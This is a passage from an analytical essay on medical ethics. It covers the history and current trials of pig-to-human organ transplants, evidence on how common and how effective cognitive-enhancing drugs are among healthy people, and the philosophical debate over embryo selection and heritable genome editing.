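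These differences allow a rough test of whether the moratoria delayed the technology. The United States, Britain and Switzerland had no standing ban, and surgeons there did not achieve a lasting pig organ transplant either. The moratoria therefore probably delayed heart and kidney transplants very little. They may have done more to delay transplants of pig cells, which some researchers were ready to try.

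Starting in 2001, Rafael Valdés and his team in Mexico City put pig cells into at least 22 children and teenagers with diabetes, two of them from Canada, although the Nuffield working party had wanted adults to go first. He reported that two patients needed no insulin for several months and that half needed much less. Members of the International Xenotransplantation Association, the field's professional body, condemned the trial, and the local authorities eventually stopped it. The Australian infectious disease specialist Peter Collignon had warned that countries with weak rules would become havens for such work. In 2004 the World Health Assembly urged its 192 member states to permit xenotransplantation only where national health authorities could supervise it.

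### What is known about transmission to patients

There is no recorded case of a pig retrovirus infecting a patient. In 1999 Paradis and colleagues reported in *Science* finding no infection in 160 people treated with living pig tissue, most of them in a Russian experiment that passed their blood through the tissue. Weiss warned in the same journal that "no evidence of risk" differs from "evidence of no risk".

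Some arithmetic supports him. If none of 160 people has an infection, the true rate could still be almost 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Suppose, for illustration, that one transplant in 100,000 would start an epidemic that killed a million people. Each operation would then cause ten deaths on average and save at most one life. Doctors would need about 300,000 recipients without a single case to rule out a risk of that size from patients' records alone. There is no evidence that the risk is anything like this high, but patients' records won't be able to show that it is lower for a very long time, so reassurance has to come from other sources.

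Some of the evidence comes from virology. In *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation*, which sets out the current consensus of the International Xenotransplantation Association, Hawthorne, Wolf and colleagues (2026) report that the pig retroviruses mostly infect only certain laboratory cell lines. They also report that nobody has found an infection in farm or abattoir workers, who are often in contact with pigs. This evidence is helpful but incomplete, because transplant recipients, unlike these workers, have a pig organ inside them and take drugs to suppress their immune systems. Cheng also describes an experiment in which mice with weakened immune systems became infected after receiving pig cells.

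Since 2017 scientists have also been able to use gene editing to disable every copy of the retrovirus in a pig's DNA. The company eGenesis does this in the pigs it breeds for kidneys. Its main rival, United Therapeutics, relies on selective breeding, testing and monitoring, so the two leading companies have given different answers to the question Patience and his colleagues raised.

### The forecasts and the "certainty trough"

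In 1969 the immunologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar predicted that animal organs would solve the transplant problem one day, "maybe in less than 15 years". The 15 years ended in 1984, the year Baby Fae died. The Nuffield Council reported Imutran's prediction of pig transplants for 1996, but recommended that nobody attempt one until the safeguards were in place. The council itself predicted only that animal organs might one day add significantly to the supply. Thom and colleagues, who quote Medawar, unfairly attribute Imutran's prediction to the council.

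Investors were bolder. The Swiss drug company Sandoz, now part of Novartis, bought Imutran in 1996, and by the end of the decade 13 companies were working on xenotransplantation. The investment bank Salomon Brothers estimated that the market might be worth about $6 billion by 2010, but no company was selling animal organs for transplant by then.

In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) asked British scientists, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives to look back on these hopes soon after the disappointment. One researcher remembered heart surgeons talking as if everyone would "automatically go in and have your pig heart put in" at fifty. He thought drug companies had paid for much of the work because every recipient would need their anti-rejection drugs. Others had believed the rest would be easy once they overcame hyperacute rejection, but they then encountered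 further immune reactions.

A government regulator said that the regulatory body had a transplant surgeon and no neurologist because whole organs had seemed "just round the corner". By the time of that remark, treatments that put pig cells into the brain were a more likely prospect than whole organs. The forecast had therefore affected even who was chosen to scrutinize the technology.

Brown and Michael borrowed the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of the "certainty trough" to explain who had believed what. The trough is the dip in a graph of people's uncertainty against their distance from the laboratory. Uncertainty is high among the people who do the experiments, because they see how often things go wrong. It is lower among the people who use the results, such as investors, officials and patients' groups, because they see the published findings and not the failed attempts. It rises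 again among outsiders and opponents, who are furthest from the laboratory and doubt the whole project for reasons of their own.

Brown and Michael added that scientists who are raising money speak as users of their own research, so the same person can be cautious in the laboratory and confident in front of investors. They also said that the trough narrows over time, as more users learn what the makers already knew.

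The idea fits the interviews well, but they are a weak test of it, because Brown and Michael present only a small sample and asked people to recall beliefs that events had since discredited. One interview is also hard to reconcile with the idea, because it shows that at least some of the makers had been as sure as the users. In it, a kidney surgeon who had worked on the immunology himself admitted that he and many colleagues "did not realise it was going to be a long haul".

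People also differed on whether they had learned anything general. The chair of a kidney patients' organisation said that patients now thought stem cells had overtaken pig organs. A researcher at the Roslin Institute expected stem cells to run into "the same brick walls". He also thought that xenotransplantation might return in a second phase, with new people and more robust technologies. His forecast was much better than the bank's, though much vaguer, because he would not say when this might happen.

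In 2006 the government abolished UKXIRA because it had so little to regulate. According to ISOU, still no xenotransplants had taken place in Britain by the end of 2025, which is true if one leaves out early experiments like the one in Bristol.

### Pig hearts and kidneys in patients

The second phase began with gene editing. In January 2022 surgeons at the University of Maryland gave David Bennett, a man in his fifties with weeks to live, a heart from a pig with ten genetic changes. The FDA allowed the operation under its "compassionate use" scheme, which lets very ill patients try unproven treatments outside a trial. The heart worked at once, and Bennett lived for 60 days after the surgery.

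Doctors then found porcine cytomegalovirus in him, a herpesvirus rather than the retrovirus. Tests on the donor pig had missed it several times. Hawthorne and colleagues write that this virus does not infect human cells. It can still cause inflammation and clotting problems when it arrives inside an organ, and they think it probably contributed to the early failure of at least one human heart transplant. After 25 years of worry about epidemics, the first serious viral problem with a pig organ threatened only the patient, as far as anyone knows. Screening the herd was the right rule, but the tests were not sensitive enough.

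Kidneys have done better, partly because a patient whose pig kidney fails can go back to dialysis. The first living recipient of a gene-edited pig kidney received it in Boston in March 2024 and died 52 days later of heart disease that his doctors considered unrelated to the transplant. The next two patients were in New York. One, who also received a heart pump, died within three months. The other had her transplant in November 2024 and went home to Alabama, but surgeons removed the kidney in April 2025 after complications from an infection, according to NYU Langone Health's *First gene edited pig kidney transplant clinical trial begins*.

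Tim Andrews, 66, received a pig kidney in Boston in January 2025 and lived without dialysis for 271 days. His doctors reported the case in *The Lancet* in September 2026. Mass General Brigham's *How a pig-kidney xenotransplant served as a successful bridge to human transplant* describes an early bout of rejection, which treatment stopped. After about six months Andrews had an infection, and his doctors reduced his immunosuppressive drugs. The kidney then developed damage to its small blood vessels and failed. In January 2026 he received a human kidney, which worked immediately. The doctors found no sign that any pig pathogen had infected him, or that the pig kidney had made his body more likely to reject a human one.

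The longest-lived patient of the 1960s also had about nine months with a chimpanzee's kidneys, so after sixty years of work, pig kidneys had lasted about as long as chimpanzee kidneys. But Andrews was still alive at the end of the nine months. Another patient has since broken the record. In September 2026, Renal Interventions' *"Encouraging" early data shared from first kidney xenotransplant patients* gave the company's figures for the five people who had received eGenesis kidneys. Three had gone more than eight months without dialysis, one of whom was past nine months and still had the kidney. Two of the five had moved on to human kidneys. The numbers are small and come from a company that is seeking approval and that also helped pay for the study of Andrews, but whether a patient is on dialysis is hard to get wrong.

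Two trials should give a clearer answer. United Therapeutics' trial, EXPAND, began in New York in late 2025. Its doctors planned to treat six patients first, wait 12 weeks between the first and the second, and have an independent committee examine the results before continuing. DecenTrialz's *Study to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy of the 10 GE Xenokidney*, a copy of the registry entry, gives a target of 50 participants. They must either be unsuitable for a human kidney transplant or be more likely to die or still be without a transplant after five years than to receive one. The FDA has also cleared RESTORE, in which eGenesis plans to treat 33 patients aged 50 to 70 who are on the waiting list for a human kidney. The company expects to start in early 2027.

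### Which of the safeguards survive

Of the early rules, lifelong monitoring has survived best. Hawthorne and colleagues call long-term monitoring "non-negotiable". A copy of the EXPAND trial's registry entry on the website Syfrah (2025) lists the last participant's last visit as October 2075. The youngest people now eligible would then be about 90.

Nobody has settled what to do about a patient who stops attending appointments. The trial's organisers reduce the problem by excluding anyone whose record of ignoring medical advice suggests they might not comply. This is sensible, but it means the doctors are selecting patients for obedience because they cannot enforce it. It could also exclude people who missed appointments because they were poor or lived far away, and Hawthorne and colleagues want trial budgets to cover travel and remote testing.

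The association puts the patient's freedom ahead of the household's consent. Hawthorne and colleagues advise doctors to teach close contacts about the risks and symptoms, but reject making their consent a condition of the operation unless the law requires it. This position is easier to defend now than it would have been in 1997, because there is more evidence about the retroviruses. However, several members of the group have ties to companies in the field, and no similar group represented the contacts.

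Breeders have accepted the demand for clean herds. In 2024 United Therapeutics opened a pathogen-free pig facility in Virginia that can supply about 125 organs a year (United Therapeutics, 2024). There has been less progress on the independent register of recipients. The World Health Organization and the association keep an inventory of trials, but in 2026 Hawthorne and colleagues were still asking for a comprehensive register that would follow patients across countries.

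The rule that recipients should keep their claim to a human organ has held so far, as Andrews's second transplant shows, but it may not be popular. ISOU published a 2024 survey of 3,193 people in which 58% thought that someone with a working animal organ should have lower priority for a human one. A person whose pig kidney works does need another kidney less urgently. But if patients lose their place in the queue by accepting a pig kidney, those with a fair chance of a human kidney will have a good reason to refuse.

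Bach's demand that the public decide first has mostly lapsed. In the same survey, 65% thought xenotransplantation should definitely or probably be allowed, but a survey is not the deliberation he had in mind. American surgeons went ahead with transplants in 2022 with the FDA's permission and no national debate.

Britain now has to rebuild the oversight it abolished. In December 2025 ISOU recommended restoring and updating guidance from 2006, creating a new advisory committee and inviting the Nuffield Council to revise its 1996 report. It wants the country's ordinary medicines regulator to lead. That seems wise, because a body that regulates only one technology is easy to close when the technology is slow to arrive. The FDA had other work during the years when nobody was transplanting pig organs, so it was still operating when someone asked permission to try.

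### What happened to the animal objections

Objections to using animals as donors succeeded in the case of apes and monkeys. Christiaan Barnard, who performed the first human heart transplant, put a baboon's heart into one patient and a chimpanzee's into another in the 1970s, and gave up partly because he "became too attached to the chimpanzee". The Nuffield working party endorsed special protection for primates and said that other species should supply the organs. Researchers have kept to this, though also for practical reasons, since primates breed slowly and a virus from a close relative may infect us more easily.

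Primates still die in this research as recipients of pig organs. In 2000 the British campaign group Uncaged published leaked documents about experiments that Imutran had commissioned from a contract laboratory. According to Cheng, the documents revealed undue suffering, breaches of laboratory standards and inaccurate reports of results. Imutran went to court to stop the publication but eventually failed. It moved its research to the United States. UKXIRA's remit included animal welfare, but it was the campaigners who made these failures public.

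Objections to using pigs have mostly failed. The usual defence is that a society that kills pigs for food can hardly refuse to kill a few to save lives. This is a strong reply to people who eat pork, but it doesn't address the view that eating pork is wrong. In ISOU's survey, 31% of people who opposed xenotransplantation gave as a main reason that animals should not be genetically modified solely for their organs, and 24% objected to keeping them indoors in sterile conditions.

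The second objection reveals a conflict between two of the 1996 recommendations. To keep viruses out of a herd, breeders may deliver piglets by Caesarean section, take them from their mothers early and raise them indoors. These measures make the organs safer for the public but the pigs' lives less natural. The working party saw the problem and asked regulators to pay particular attention to reducing the harm, but it still wanted the pathogens excluded.

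At a 2022 London symposium described by Thom and colleagues, the ethicist Brendan Parent asked whether organs engineered in a laboratory might do the same job without harming animals. The Nuffield working party had considered that alternative in 1996, and surgeons still have no laboratory-grown heart or kidney to transplant.

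## Drugs for healthy minds: a debate that assumed wide use

The drugs in the debate over cognitive enhancement already existed. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) and mixed amphetamine salts (Adderall) treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil treats narcolepsy and other sleep disorders. Healthy students had been taking amphetamine to stay awake before exams since at least 1937, when an editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* reported that students in Minnesota were getting it from drug stores. From about 2000, bioethicists and neuroscientists described the practice as new and spreading fast. They greatly overestimated the evidence that it was common and that the drugs helped healthy people think better.

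### From one college to "a fact of life"

Nine scientists and ethicists wrote in *Neurocognitive Enhancement* (Farah, Illes and colleagues, 2004) that drugs for improving normal minds were "already a fact of life for many people in our society". They contrasted the drugs with brain implants and other devices, whose use for enhancement was still hypothetical. They noted that in some American school districts more boys took methylphenidate than could plausibly have ADHD, and wrote that as many as 16% of students on some campuses might be using stimulants as study aids.

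The 16% came from a single small college. For *Student Perceptions of Methylphenidate Abuse at a Public Liberal Arts College* (Babcock and Byrne, 2000), Babcock, then a psychology student, put a questionnaire in the mailboxes of all 1,401 students and got 283 back. Of the respondents, 16.6% had at some time taken Ritalin "for fun (nonmedical purposes)", and 12.7% had snorted it. The questionnaire had no questions about studying. Babcock and Byrne warned that the respondents might not be typical.

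In 2007, Barbara Sahakian, a neuroscientist who had worked on the 2004 article, and Sharon Morein-Zamir published a commentary in *Nature* asking readers whether they would take such drugs. So many people responded that *Nature* opened an online poll in January 2008. *Poll results* (Maher, 2008) reported that 1,400 people from 60 countries took part, and that one in five had used drugs for non-medical reasons to improve their focus, concentration or memory. Of these users, 62% had taken methylphenidate and 44% modafinil. Roughly equal numbers took the drugs daily, weekly, monthly, and once a year or less. About half had experienced unpleasant side effects.

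That December *Nature* published *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy* (Greely, Sahakian and colleagues, 2008), a proposal by seven authors, including Sahakian, Martha Farah and the journal's editor, Philip Campbell. The journal had also helped pay for the seminar that produced it. Greely and colleagues began with students who buy and sell pills "to get higher grades". They wrote that almost 7% of American university students had used stimulants this way, and that on some campuses up to 25% had done so in the past year. They cited the poll as a sign that others were doing the same.

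### The proposal

Greely and colleagues wanted society to presume that competent adults may use drugs to improve their thinking. They compared the drugs to education, exercise and sleep, which also change the brain. They rejected three common objections. The first was that taking a drug is cheating. They replied that it is cheating only if the rules forbid it, and that anyone writing such a rule would have to explain why it allows private tutors and double espressos. The second was that the drugs are unnatural, and they replied that houses and clothes are too. The third was that these substances are drugs, and they replied that the law treats caffeine differently from heroin because caffeine is less harmful.

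They took safety, coercion and fairness more seriously. They asked for research on the risks and benefits, guidelines from professional bodies, public education, and limited changes to the law. They argued that the law should stop making felons of people who seek safe enhancers, and that regulators should let companies market such drugs to healthy adults once the companies had shown the drugs to be safe and effective.

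The proposal was fairly cautious, since much of it depended on research that nobody had done. But its urgency came from the claim that use was already considerable and would grow. Farah and colleagues had been more hesitant about new laws, but they also argued that "not to decide is to decide", because people were not waiting for a policy.

### What each moral argument needs

The main arguments against these drugs depend on different factual assumptions. Some fail if the drugs do nothing, and a few fail if hardly anyone takes them.

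| Argument | Does the drug have to work? | Must many people take it? |
|---|---|---|
| It may harm the user | No | No |
| An employer may order staff to take it | No, if the employer thinks it works | No |
| People may feel they must keep up | No, if they think it works | Yes, or people must think so |
| It gives an unfair advantage in an exam | Yes | No |
| It widens the gap between rich and poor | Yes | Yes, among the rich |
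| It makes the user less authentic | It must change the user's mind, for better or worse | No |

The safety argument depends least on either premise. Evidence that the drugs don't work strengthens it, because even a small risk is too much if a healthy person gets no benefit.

Coercion can be direct, as when American soldiers must take medication because their commanders order it. Greely and colleagues would have allowed such rules only for particular jobs, perhaps including surgery, and only for a large gain in safety. Pressure to take drugs to keep up with competitors is harder to regulate. A ban would relieve it, but Farah and colleagues pointed out that a ban also coerces people who would like to take a safe drug.

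This pressure can also come from a mistaken belief about how many people use the drugs. In the *Nature* poll, 86% of respondents thought healthy children under 16 should not have the drugs, but a third would feel pressure to give them to their own children if others at school were taking them. Parents who wrongly believe that everyone else's children take Ritalin will feel the same pressure. An ethicist who warns about this pressure by overstating how many people use a drug may therefore help to create it.

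Fairness depends much more on what the drugs do. If a pill improves a candidate's score for one afternoon, the examiner learns less about what the candidate knows. If it helps the candidate learn, it has the same effect as good teaching, which we also distribute unfairly. Farah and colleagues thought drugs might reduce inequality, because pills are easier to hand out than good schools. In one experiment they described, methylphenidate improved working memory most in people whose working memory was weakest to begin with. If that held more generally, giving everyone the drug would narrow the gap between students.

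The authenticity argument is more philosophical. Critics worried that someone who succeeds with a pill has not really done it themselves, and Leon Kass's council had pressed a version of this argument in *Beyond Therapy*. Philosophers who tried to settle the matter were soon arguing about what a "true self" is. Gordon (2022), in *Cognitive enhancement and authenticity*, suggests asking about particular beliefs instead. If a memory drug made someone keep a belief whatever the evidence, the belief would resemble the product of brainwashing. There would be no such problem if the drug only helped them remember something and good evidence could still change their mind.

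This test is useful for beliefs, but it does not quite capture the worry about effort. A student who crams on Adderall may hold reasonable beliefs about organic chemistry and still feel that the grade is not really hers. Interviews can show whether people feel this way. *Enhancement, ethics and society* (Pickersgill and Hogle, 2015) describes work by Ilina Singh, who talked to more than 150 children with an ADHD diagnosis in Britain and the United States. Some thought their medicine helped them act as they believed they should. The children were patients, so their answers are only a rough guide to what healthy users would say.

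### How many people take them

The *Nature* poll was open to anyone, and people who use a drug are probably more likely to answer a poll about it. Suppose, for example, that a journal has 10,000 readers, 500 of whom (5%) have used the drugs. If 10% of the users and 2% of the others answer a poll, the journal receives 50 replies from users and 190 from everyone else. It would then report that 21% of respondents have used the drugs, about four times the share among all its readers.

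More generally, if a share *u* of the readers are users, and users are *k* times as likely to reply, the poll will show a share of

*ku* / (*ku* + 1 − *u*).

The number of replies does not appear in this formula, so if the journal had ten times as many readers and got 2,400 replies instead of 240, the answer would still be 21%.

The same reasoning applies to Babcock and Byrne's survey, in which about 47 of the 283 respondents had taken Ritalin for fun. If users were three times as likely as other students to return the form, the true share at the college was about 6%, but nobody knows whether they were. The survey may also have missed some users because they were afraid to answer. Nobody knows how many of *Nature*'s readers take these drugs either, so it is impossible to say how far off the poll was.

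Researchers usually reduce self-selection by choosing people at random and then following up with them for an answer. *Non-medical use of prescription stimulants among US college students* (McCabe, Knight and colleagues, 2005) used a 2001 survey of 10,904 randomly selected students at 119 colleges. Of these students, 6.9% had ever taken a prescription stimulant without a doctor's orders, 4.1% had in the past year and 2.1% had in the past month. Only about 52% of the students approached replied, so some self-selection was still possible, but use was not significantly related to a college's response rate.

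This survey was the source of the figures in the 2008 proposal, but it doesn't support the way Greely and colleagues used them. McCabe and colleagues did not ask students why they took the drugs, so the 7% included people who wanted to stay awake at a party or lose weight. Users had lower grades than other students on average and were more likely to use marijuana and cocaine, which suggests many were not taking the drugs to get ahead. The 25% was the highest figure for any college. About 90 students replied at a typical college, and the highest result from 119 small samples usually overstates the true rate. At 20 of the colleges, nobody reported any use in the past year.

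Surveys that did ask about motive mostly found low rates of use for enhancement. Schleim and Quednow (2018) collected several of these surveys in *How Realistic Are the Scientific Assumptions of the Neuroenhancement Debate?* In the Netherlands, 1.7% of students took prescription drugs for enhancement at least sometimes. In Britain and Ireland, 3.4% were currently taking modafinil for this purpose and 0.8% were taking methylphenidate. In Switzerland, 3.7% had ever taken methylphenidate solely to think better. Frequent use can be rare even where lifetime use is high. In one study, 16.2% of respondents had used stimulants non-medically, but only 2.5% did so two or three times a week or more.

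Schleim and Quednow conclude that use is much less common than the debate assumed, and that there is no evidence it has grown in twenty years. The first conclusion is sound, but the second is too strong for the United States. In the early 2010s Monitoring the Future, a long-running national survey, found that about a tenth of college students had taken Adderall without a prescription in the past year, well above the 2001 figure for all stimulants together. The share had fallen by the early 2020s. Use therefore did rise for a time, though the survey's yearly figure includes people who took a single pill recreationally.

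### What the newspapers printed

Journalists mostly repeated what academics had told them. Partridge, Bell and colleagues (2011), in *Smart Drugs "As Common As Coffee"*, analysed 142 English-language newspaper articles on the subject from 2008 to 2010. Of these, 124 mentioned how many people took the drugs, and 94% of those described use as common, increasing or both. Two-thirds of the 124 cited research in support. The most common source was the *Nature* poll, which appeared in 28 articles. One newspaper turned its result into a claim about a fifth of the world's professional scientists.

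Fifteen articles put student use at 25%, and only five of them also gave a figure for all the colleges in the survey. Nine others used the 16% figure, which traced to Babcock's mailbox survey. Of all 142 articles, 95% mentioned a possible benefit of the drugs, 58% mentioned any risk, and 15% questioned whether the drugs worked.

Partridge and colleagues also traced a claim from the press into the academic literature. In 2009 *Varsity*, a student newspaper at Cambridge, ran several articles on smart drugs, then polled 1,000 students and reported that one in ten took drugs to study. National newspapers repeated this without saying that it came from a student newspaper, and an academic article later cited the poll as evidence that use was widespread.

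The researchers could not measure how such articles affected readers, but one student in their sample told a reporter that he had first read about the drugs in *Nature* and thought they "seemed a pretty good idea".

### Whether they work

The best evidence on this comes from combining many placebo-controlled trials, as Carl Roberts and colleagues did in 2020 for single doses in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. They found that methylphenidate improved overall performance by 0.21 of a standard deviation, and modafinil by 0.12. An improvement of 0.21 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Methylphenidate had larger effects on recall and sustained attention, a little over 0.4 each. Amphetamine had no significant effect.

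An earlier analysis by Dimitris Repantis and colleagues also found that methylphenidate improved memory. According to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, that analysis found no significant improvement in attention or executive function (the ability to plan and control one's responses). The two analyses' results on attention differ, probably because trials use so many different tests. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, concluded that these drugs were no more effective than sleep, exercise or computer training, although the public sees the drugs as quite different from those methods.

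Most jobs are longer and more complex than laboratory tests of memory and attention, so *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder task, the knapsack problem. Participants were given a set of objects, each with a weight and a value, and had to choose the most valuable combination without exceeding a weight limit. Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 each took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil and a placebo on separate days. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which.

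On the drugs, people worked harder and did worse. They spent more time on each problem, about 50% more on methylphenidate, and moved more objects in and out of the knapsack. They found the best solution about as often as on the placebo, roughly half the time, but the average value of what they packed fell. People who had been above average on the placebo tended to end up below average on the drugs, while those who had been below average tended to end up above it. Chance alone would pull both groups towards the average, but would not reverse their order. Bowman and colleagues think the drugs made people more motivated but also more random in what they tried.

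This was one small experiment with single doses, and packing a knapsack is not much like revising for an exam. In an earlier trial with more mixed results, Andreas Franke and colleagues gave 39 chess players methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or a placebo before fast games against a computer. On each of the drugs, the players thought for longer, lost more games on time, and did no better overall than on the placebo. But when the researchers left out the games lost on time, players scored higher on methylphenidate and modafinil. So extra effort may help if there is enough time for it.

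Stimulants may help most with dull work. Pickersgill and Hogle describe interviews in which American students told the sociologist Scott Vrecko that Adderall and Ritalin made them feel driven and interested in their studies. A student whom the drug keeps reading past midnight might well learn more, even if it does not improve their reasoning. Stimulants also have larger effects on people who are short of sleep, according to *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy*, a 2022 review. Someone who takes modafinil after a night shift may therefore notice a real benefit, though sleep would have given them much of the same benefit.

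Forecasts of better drugs have failed so far. In 2004 Farah and colleagues expected the industry to offer "an array of new memory-enhancing drugs" soon. One of them, the Nobel laureate Eric Kandel, had co-founded a company that was testing such a drug. They also mentioned a trial in which the Alzheimer's drug donepezil had helped healthy pilots retain their flight-simulator training, but only nine of its 18 pilots took the drug. *Generating genius*, a 2014 study of reports on the trial, found that 17 of 27 headlines made a general claim about enhancement. Schleim and Quednow recount that by about 2010 many drug companies had closed their psychiatric laboratories after repeated failures. The methylphenidate that students take today was discovered in the 1940s.

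### If a better drug arrives

Philosophers can reply that none of this refutes their arguments. If a drug greatly improved healthy people's thinking, employers might demand that workers take it and the rich might get it first, and it is worth knowing what we would think about that. Gordon's test for beliefs would apply equally to a future drug or a device that connects a brain to a computer. Even Schleim and Quednow, who are very critical of the debate, say scholars should continue it as long as they get the facts right.

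The reply is correct and defends much of the literature, but it does not justify advice about what to do now. Nordmann had complained of writers who forget that their claims depend on an "if". Here the writers went further and reported that the condition had already been met. As with the imaginary pill for surgeons, an argument about an excellent drug cannot settle what a university should do about Adderall. A future device may also differ from a pill in morally important ways. For example, someone can stop taking modafinil after one bad night, but removing an implant requires surgery.

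How widely the drugs are used and how well they work also matter for setting priorities. If 2% of students occasionally take a weak drug, a university has better uses for its time than the pre-exam urine tests some writers had discussed.

### Use and the law since 2008

Few of the 2008 recommendations on the law became policy. Methylphenidate and amphetamine are still in Schedule II, the strictest US category for drugs with an accepted medical use, and regulators have not approved any drug to improve thinking in healthy people. In 2009 the American Academy of Neurology advised that its members could ethically prescribe such drugs to healthy adults, but in 2013 it advised against prescribing them to healthy children. Contrary to the proposal, Duke University began in 2011 to treat the unauthorised use of prescription drugs for academic work as cheating.

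Recent figures show little sign of an epidemic. In the US government's 2023 household survey, about 1.4% of people aged 12 and over had misused a prescription stimulant in the past year. But most surveys exclude people who take the drug as prescribed, and some of those people are healthy. Greely and colleagues noted in 2008 that patients sometimes invent symptoms of ADHD to get a prescription, or simply ask for Ritalin for busy days at work.

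This gap has probably grown, because prescriptions have become easier to get. Since 2020 American doctors have been able to prescribe stimulants online without first meeting the patient in person, and the government extended that permission through 2026. Done Global sold ADHD appointments online, and in November 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted its founder and its clinical president of conspiring to distribute Adderall illegally. Many of the company's customers no doubt had ADHD, but nobody knows how many were healthy people who wanted to work harder.

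## Choosing and editing children's genes

Children cannot reverse their parents' choice of genes the way a healthy adult can stop taking modafinil. Parents could make that choice in two ways. With in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic can make several embryos, test a few cells from each and transfer the one the parents prefer. Since 1990 clinics have done this for couples at risk of passing on a serious disease. In heritable genome editing, a scientist changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo, and the resulting child can pass on the change. Philosophers argued about both methods for years before anyone had edited an embryo, and often treated them as a single question.

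### A duty to have the best child

In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu argued that couples who use IVF should pick whichever of their embryos is likely to have the best life. He called this principle procreative beneficence and applied it to traits such as intelligence as well as to disease. He still thought the law should leave the choice to parents.

Procreative beneficence is partly an answer to the non-identity problem, which had already come up over cloning. In 2002 a deaf American couple, Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, told the *Washington Post* that they had asked a friend from a family with five generations of deafness to donate sperm, because they hoped for a deaf child. Their son was deaf. With a hearing man's sperm they would have had a different child, so as long as their son's life is worth living, he can't say that their choice made him worse off. The principle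 applies even when no one is made worse off, because it compares the children a couple could have and favours the one with the better prospects.

A mistake in editing an embryo can harm the resulting child in a way that a poor choice between embryos usually cannot. If a scientist edited an embryo so that the child was born deaf, the child could complain that without the edit she would have been able to hear. Safety is therefore a much stronger objection to editing embryos than to choosing between them.

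Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, accused Savulescu of confusing reasons with obligations. Parents have some reason to want the best for their children, but even very good parents don't do everything they think would be best for their existing children. Sparrow also doubted that anyone could say what the best human life is. Savulescu and Kahane (2009), in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, described the principle as a "significant moral reason", which other reasons can outweigh. This answers the first complaint but makes the principle less striking. The second complaint matters most when the choice is between, say, a musical child and an athletic one, and very little when one embryo would develop a fatal disease in infancy.

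It is also unclear why only the child's welfare should count. If a couple's reason for choosing an embryo does not depend on benefiting anyone in particular, they should presumably consider everyone's welfare, and might have to choose a child who would do more good over one who would be slightly happier.

Prejudice raises a further problem for procreative beneficence. In Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, describes a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and gets the chance to change a future child's skin colour. The parent finds the idea abhorrent but also feels obliged to do it. Procreative beneficence seems to support that sense of obligation, since the child would probably have an easier life. Its defenders can rightly reply that society should end the discrimination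 instead, but no couple can do that before their child is born.

### Gifts, authorship and disability

In a 2004 essay in the *Atlantic* and a later book, both called *The Case Against Perfection*, Michael Sandel argued that parents should accept a child as a gift. He thought that trying to control a child's traits shows a wish for mastery, which is a fault even if the child is no worse off, and that arguments about harm therefore missed what was wrong with designing children. He also argued that people share the costs of bad luck, for example through insurance, partly because nobody has chosen their own talents or weaknesses. If parents could choose these, he expected that successful people would feel they owed less to everyone else.

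Sandel accepted medical treatment, and he also criticised parents who push their children through endless coaching. These views are consistent, but the criticism of coaching weakens his case against genetic choice in particular, because it puts the fault in the parents' attitude. A parent can be domineering about violin practice and modest about screening embryos. The psychologist Susan Golombok and her colleagues found that parents who had used IVF were at least as warm towards their children as other parents. But most of the IVF parents had not chosen what kind of child to have, so Sandel's worry is still largely untested.

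Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), worried more about how the child would see herself. He thought someone whose parents had designed her genes might not be able to regard herself as the sole author of her life. A teenager can reject her parents' religion, but she can't reject the genes they chose for her in the same way. Habermas made an exception for preventing terrible diseases, since parents can safely assume the child would agree.

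However, a child has no control over her genes even when they come to her by chance. Habermas answered that another person's intention makes the difference. His answer seems most plausible for narrow talents. A girl whose parents had selected her for absolute pitch might feel pushed towards music, but a better memory would help her with almost anything she chose to do.

Disability scholars objected that selection lets a single trait stand for a whole person. Adrienne Asch, a bioethicist who was blind, argued that selecting against a trait implies that the world would be better without the people who have it. She also argued that much of their disadvantage comes from how society treats them. Savulescu and Kahane accepted part of this. They held that a lasting trait is a disability if it makes someone's life go worse in the circumstances they live in, so deafness might not be one in a community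 where everybody signs. But no change in society would help much with a disease such as Tay-Sachs, which usually kills in early childhood.

The objection that selection sends a bad message about disabled people is weaker against a couple who have already watched one child die than against a health service that decides which conditions to test for. After Denmark began offering prenatal screening to every pregnant woman in 2004, births of children with Down's syndrome fell by about half within two years. Private family choices can therefore change a population quickly. It is much harder to show that people with the condition are then treated worse.

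### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suspected that many people opposed enhancement because they preferred whatever already existed. In 2006 they proposed the reversal test. If someone thinks raising average intelligence would have bad consequences, Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she must believe the present average is about the best possible, and she ought to explain why.

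An opponent of raising intelligence might answer that the change itself would do harm. Bostrom and Ord reply with a thought experiment in which a chemical leaks into the water supply and damages people's thinking. Nobody can remove it, so people take a gene therapy that permanently raises their intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and if people do nothing, they will become cleverer than they were before the leak. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should then lower their intelligence to prevent this. Anyone who would let the rise happen cannot object to higher intelligence in itself.

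The reversal test helps catch careless arguments about consequences. It does not answer Sandel or Habermas, who objected to what choosing a child's genes does to the relationship between parent and child, and it cannot show that a particular technique is safe. It also works badly for traits that mainly help people who have more of them than others do. If everyone grew five centimetres taller, nobody would gain an advantage, and more people would hit their heads on doorways. Someone could reasonably oppose that change and also oppose making everyone shorter.

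### The rule against heritable changes

Regulators allowed doctors to try to alter the genes in a patient's body cells, but not in eggs, sperm or embryos. In the 1980s the NIH's committee on recombinant DNA declined to consider proposals for heritable changes, and a 1997 Council of Europe convention forbade them. The rule was easy to keep because nobody could edit an embryo precisely.

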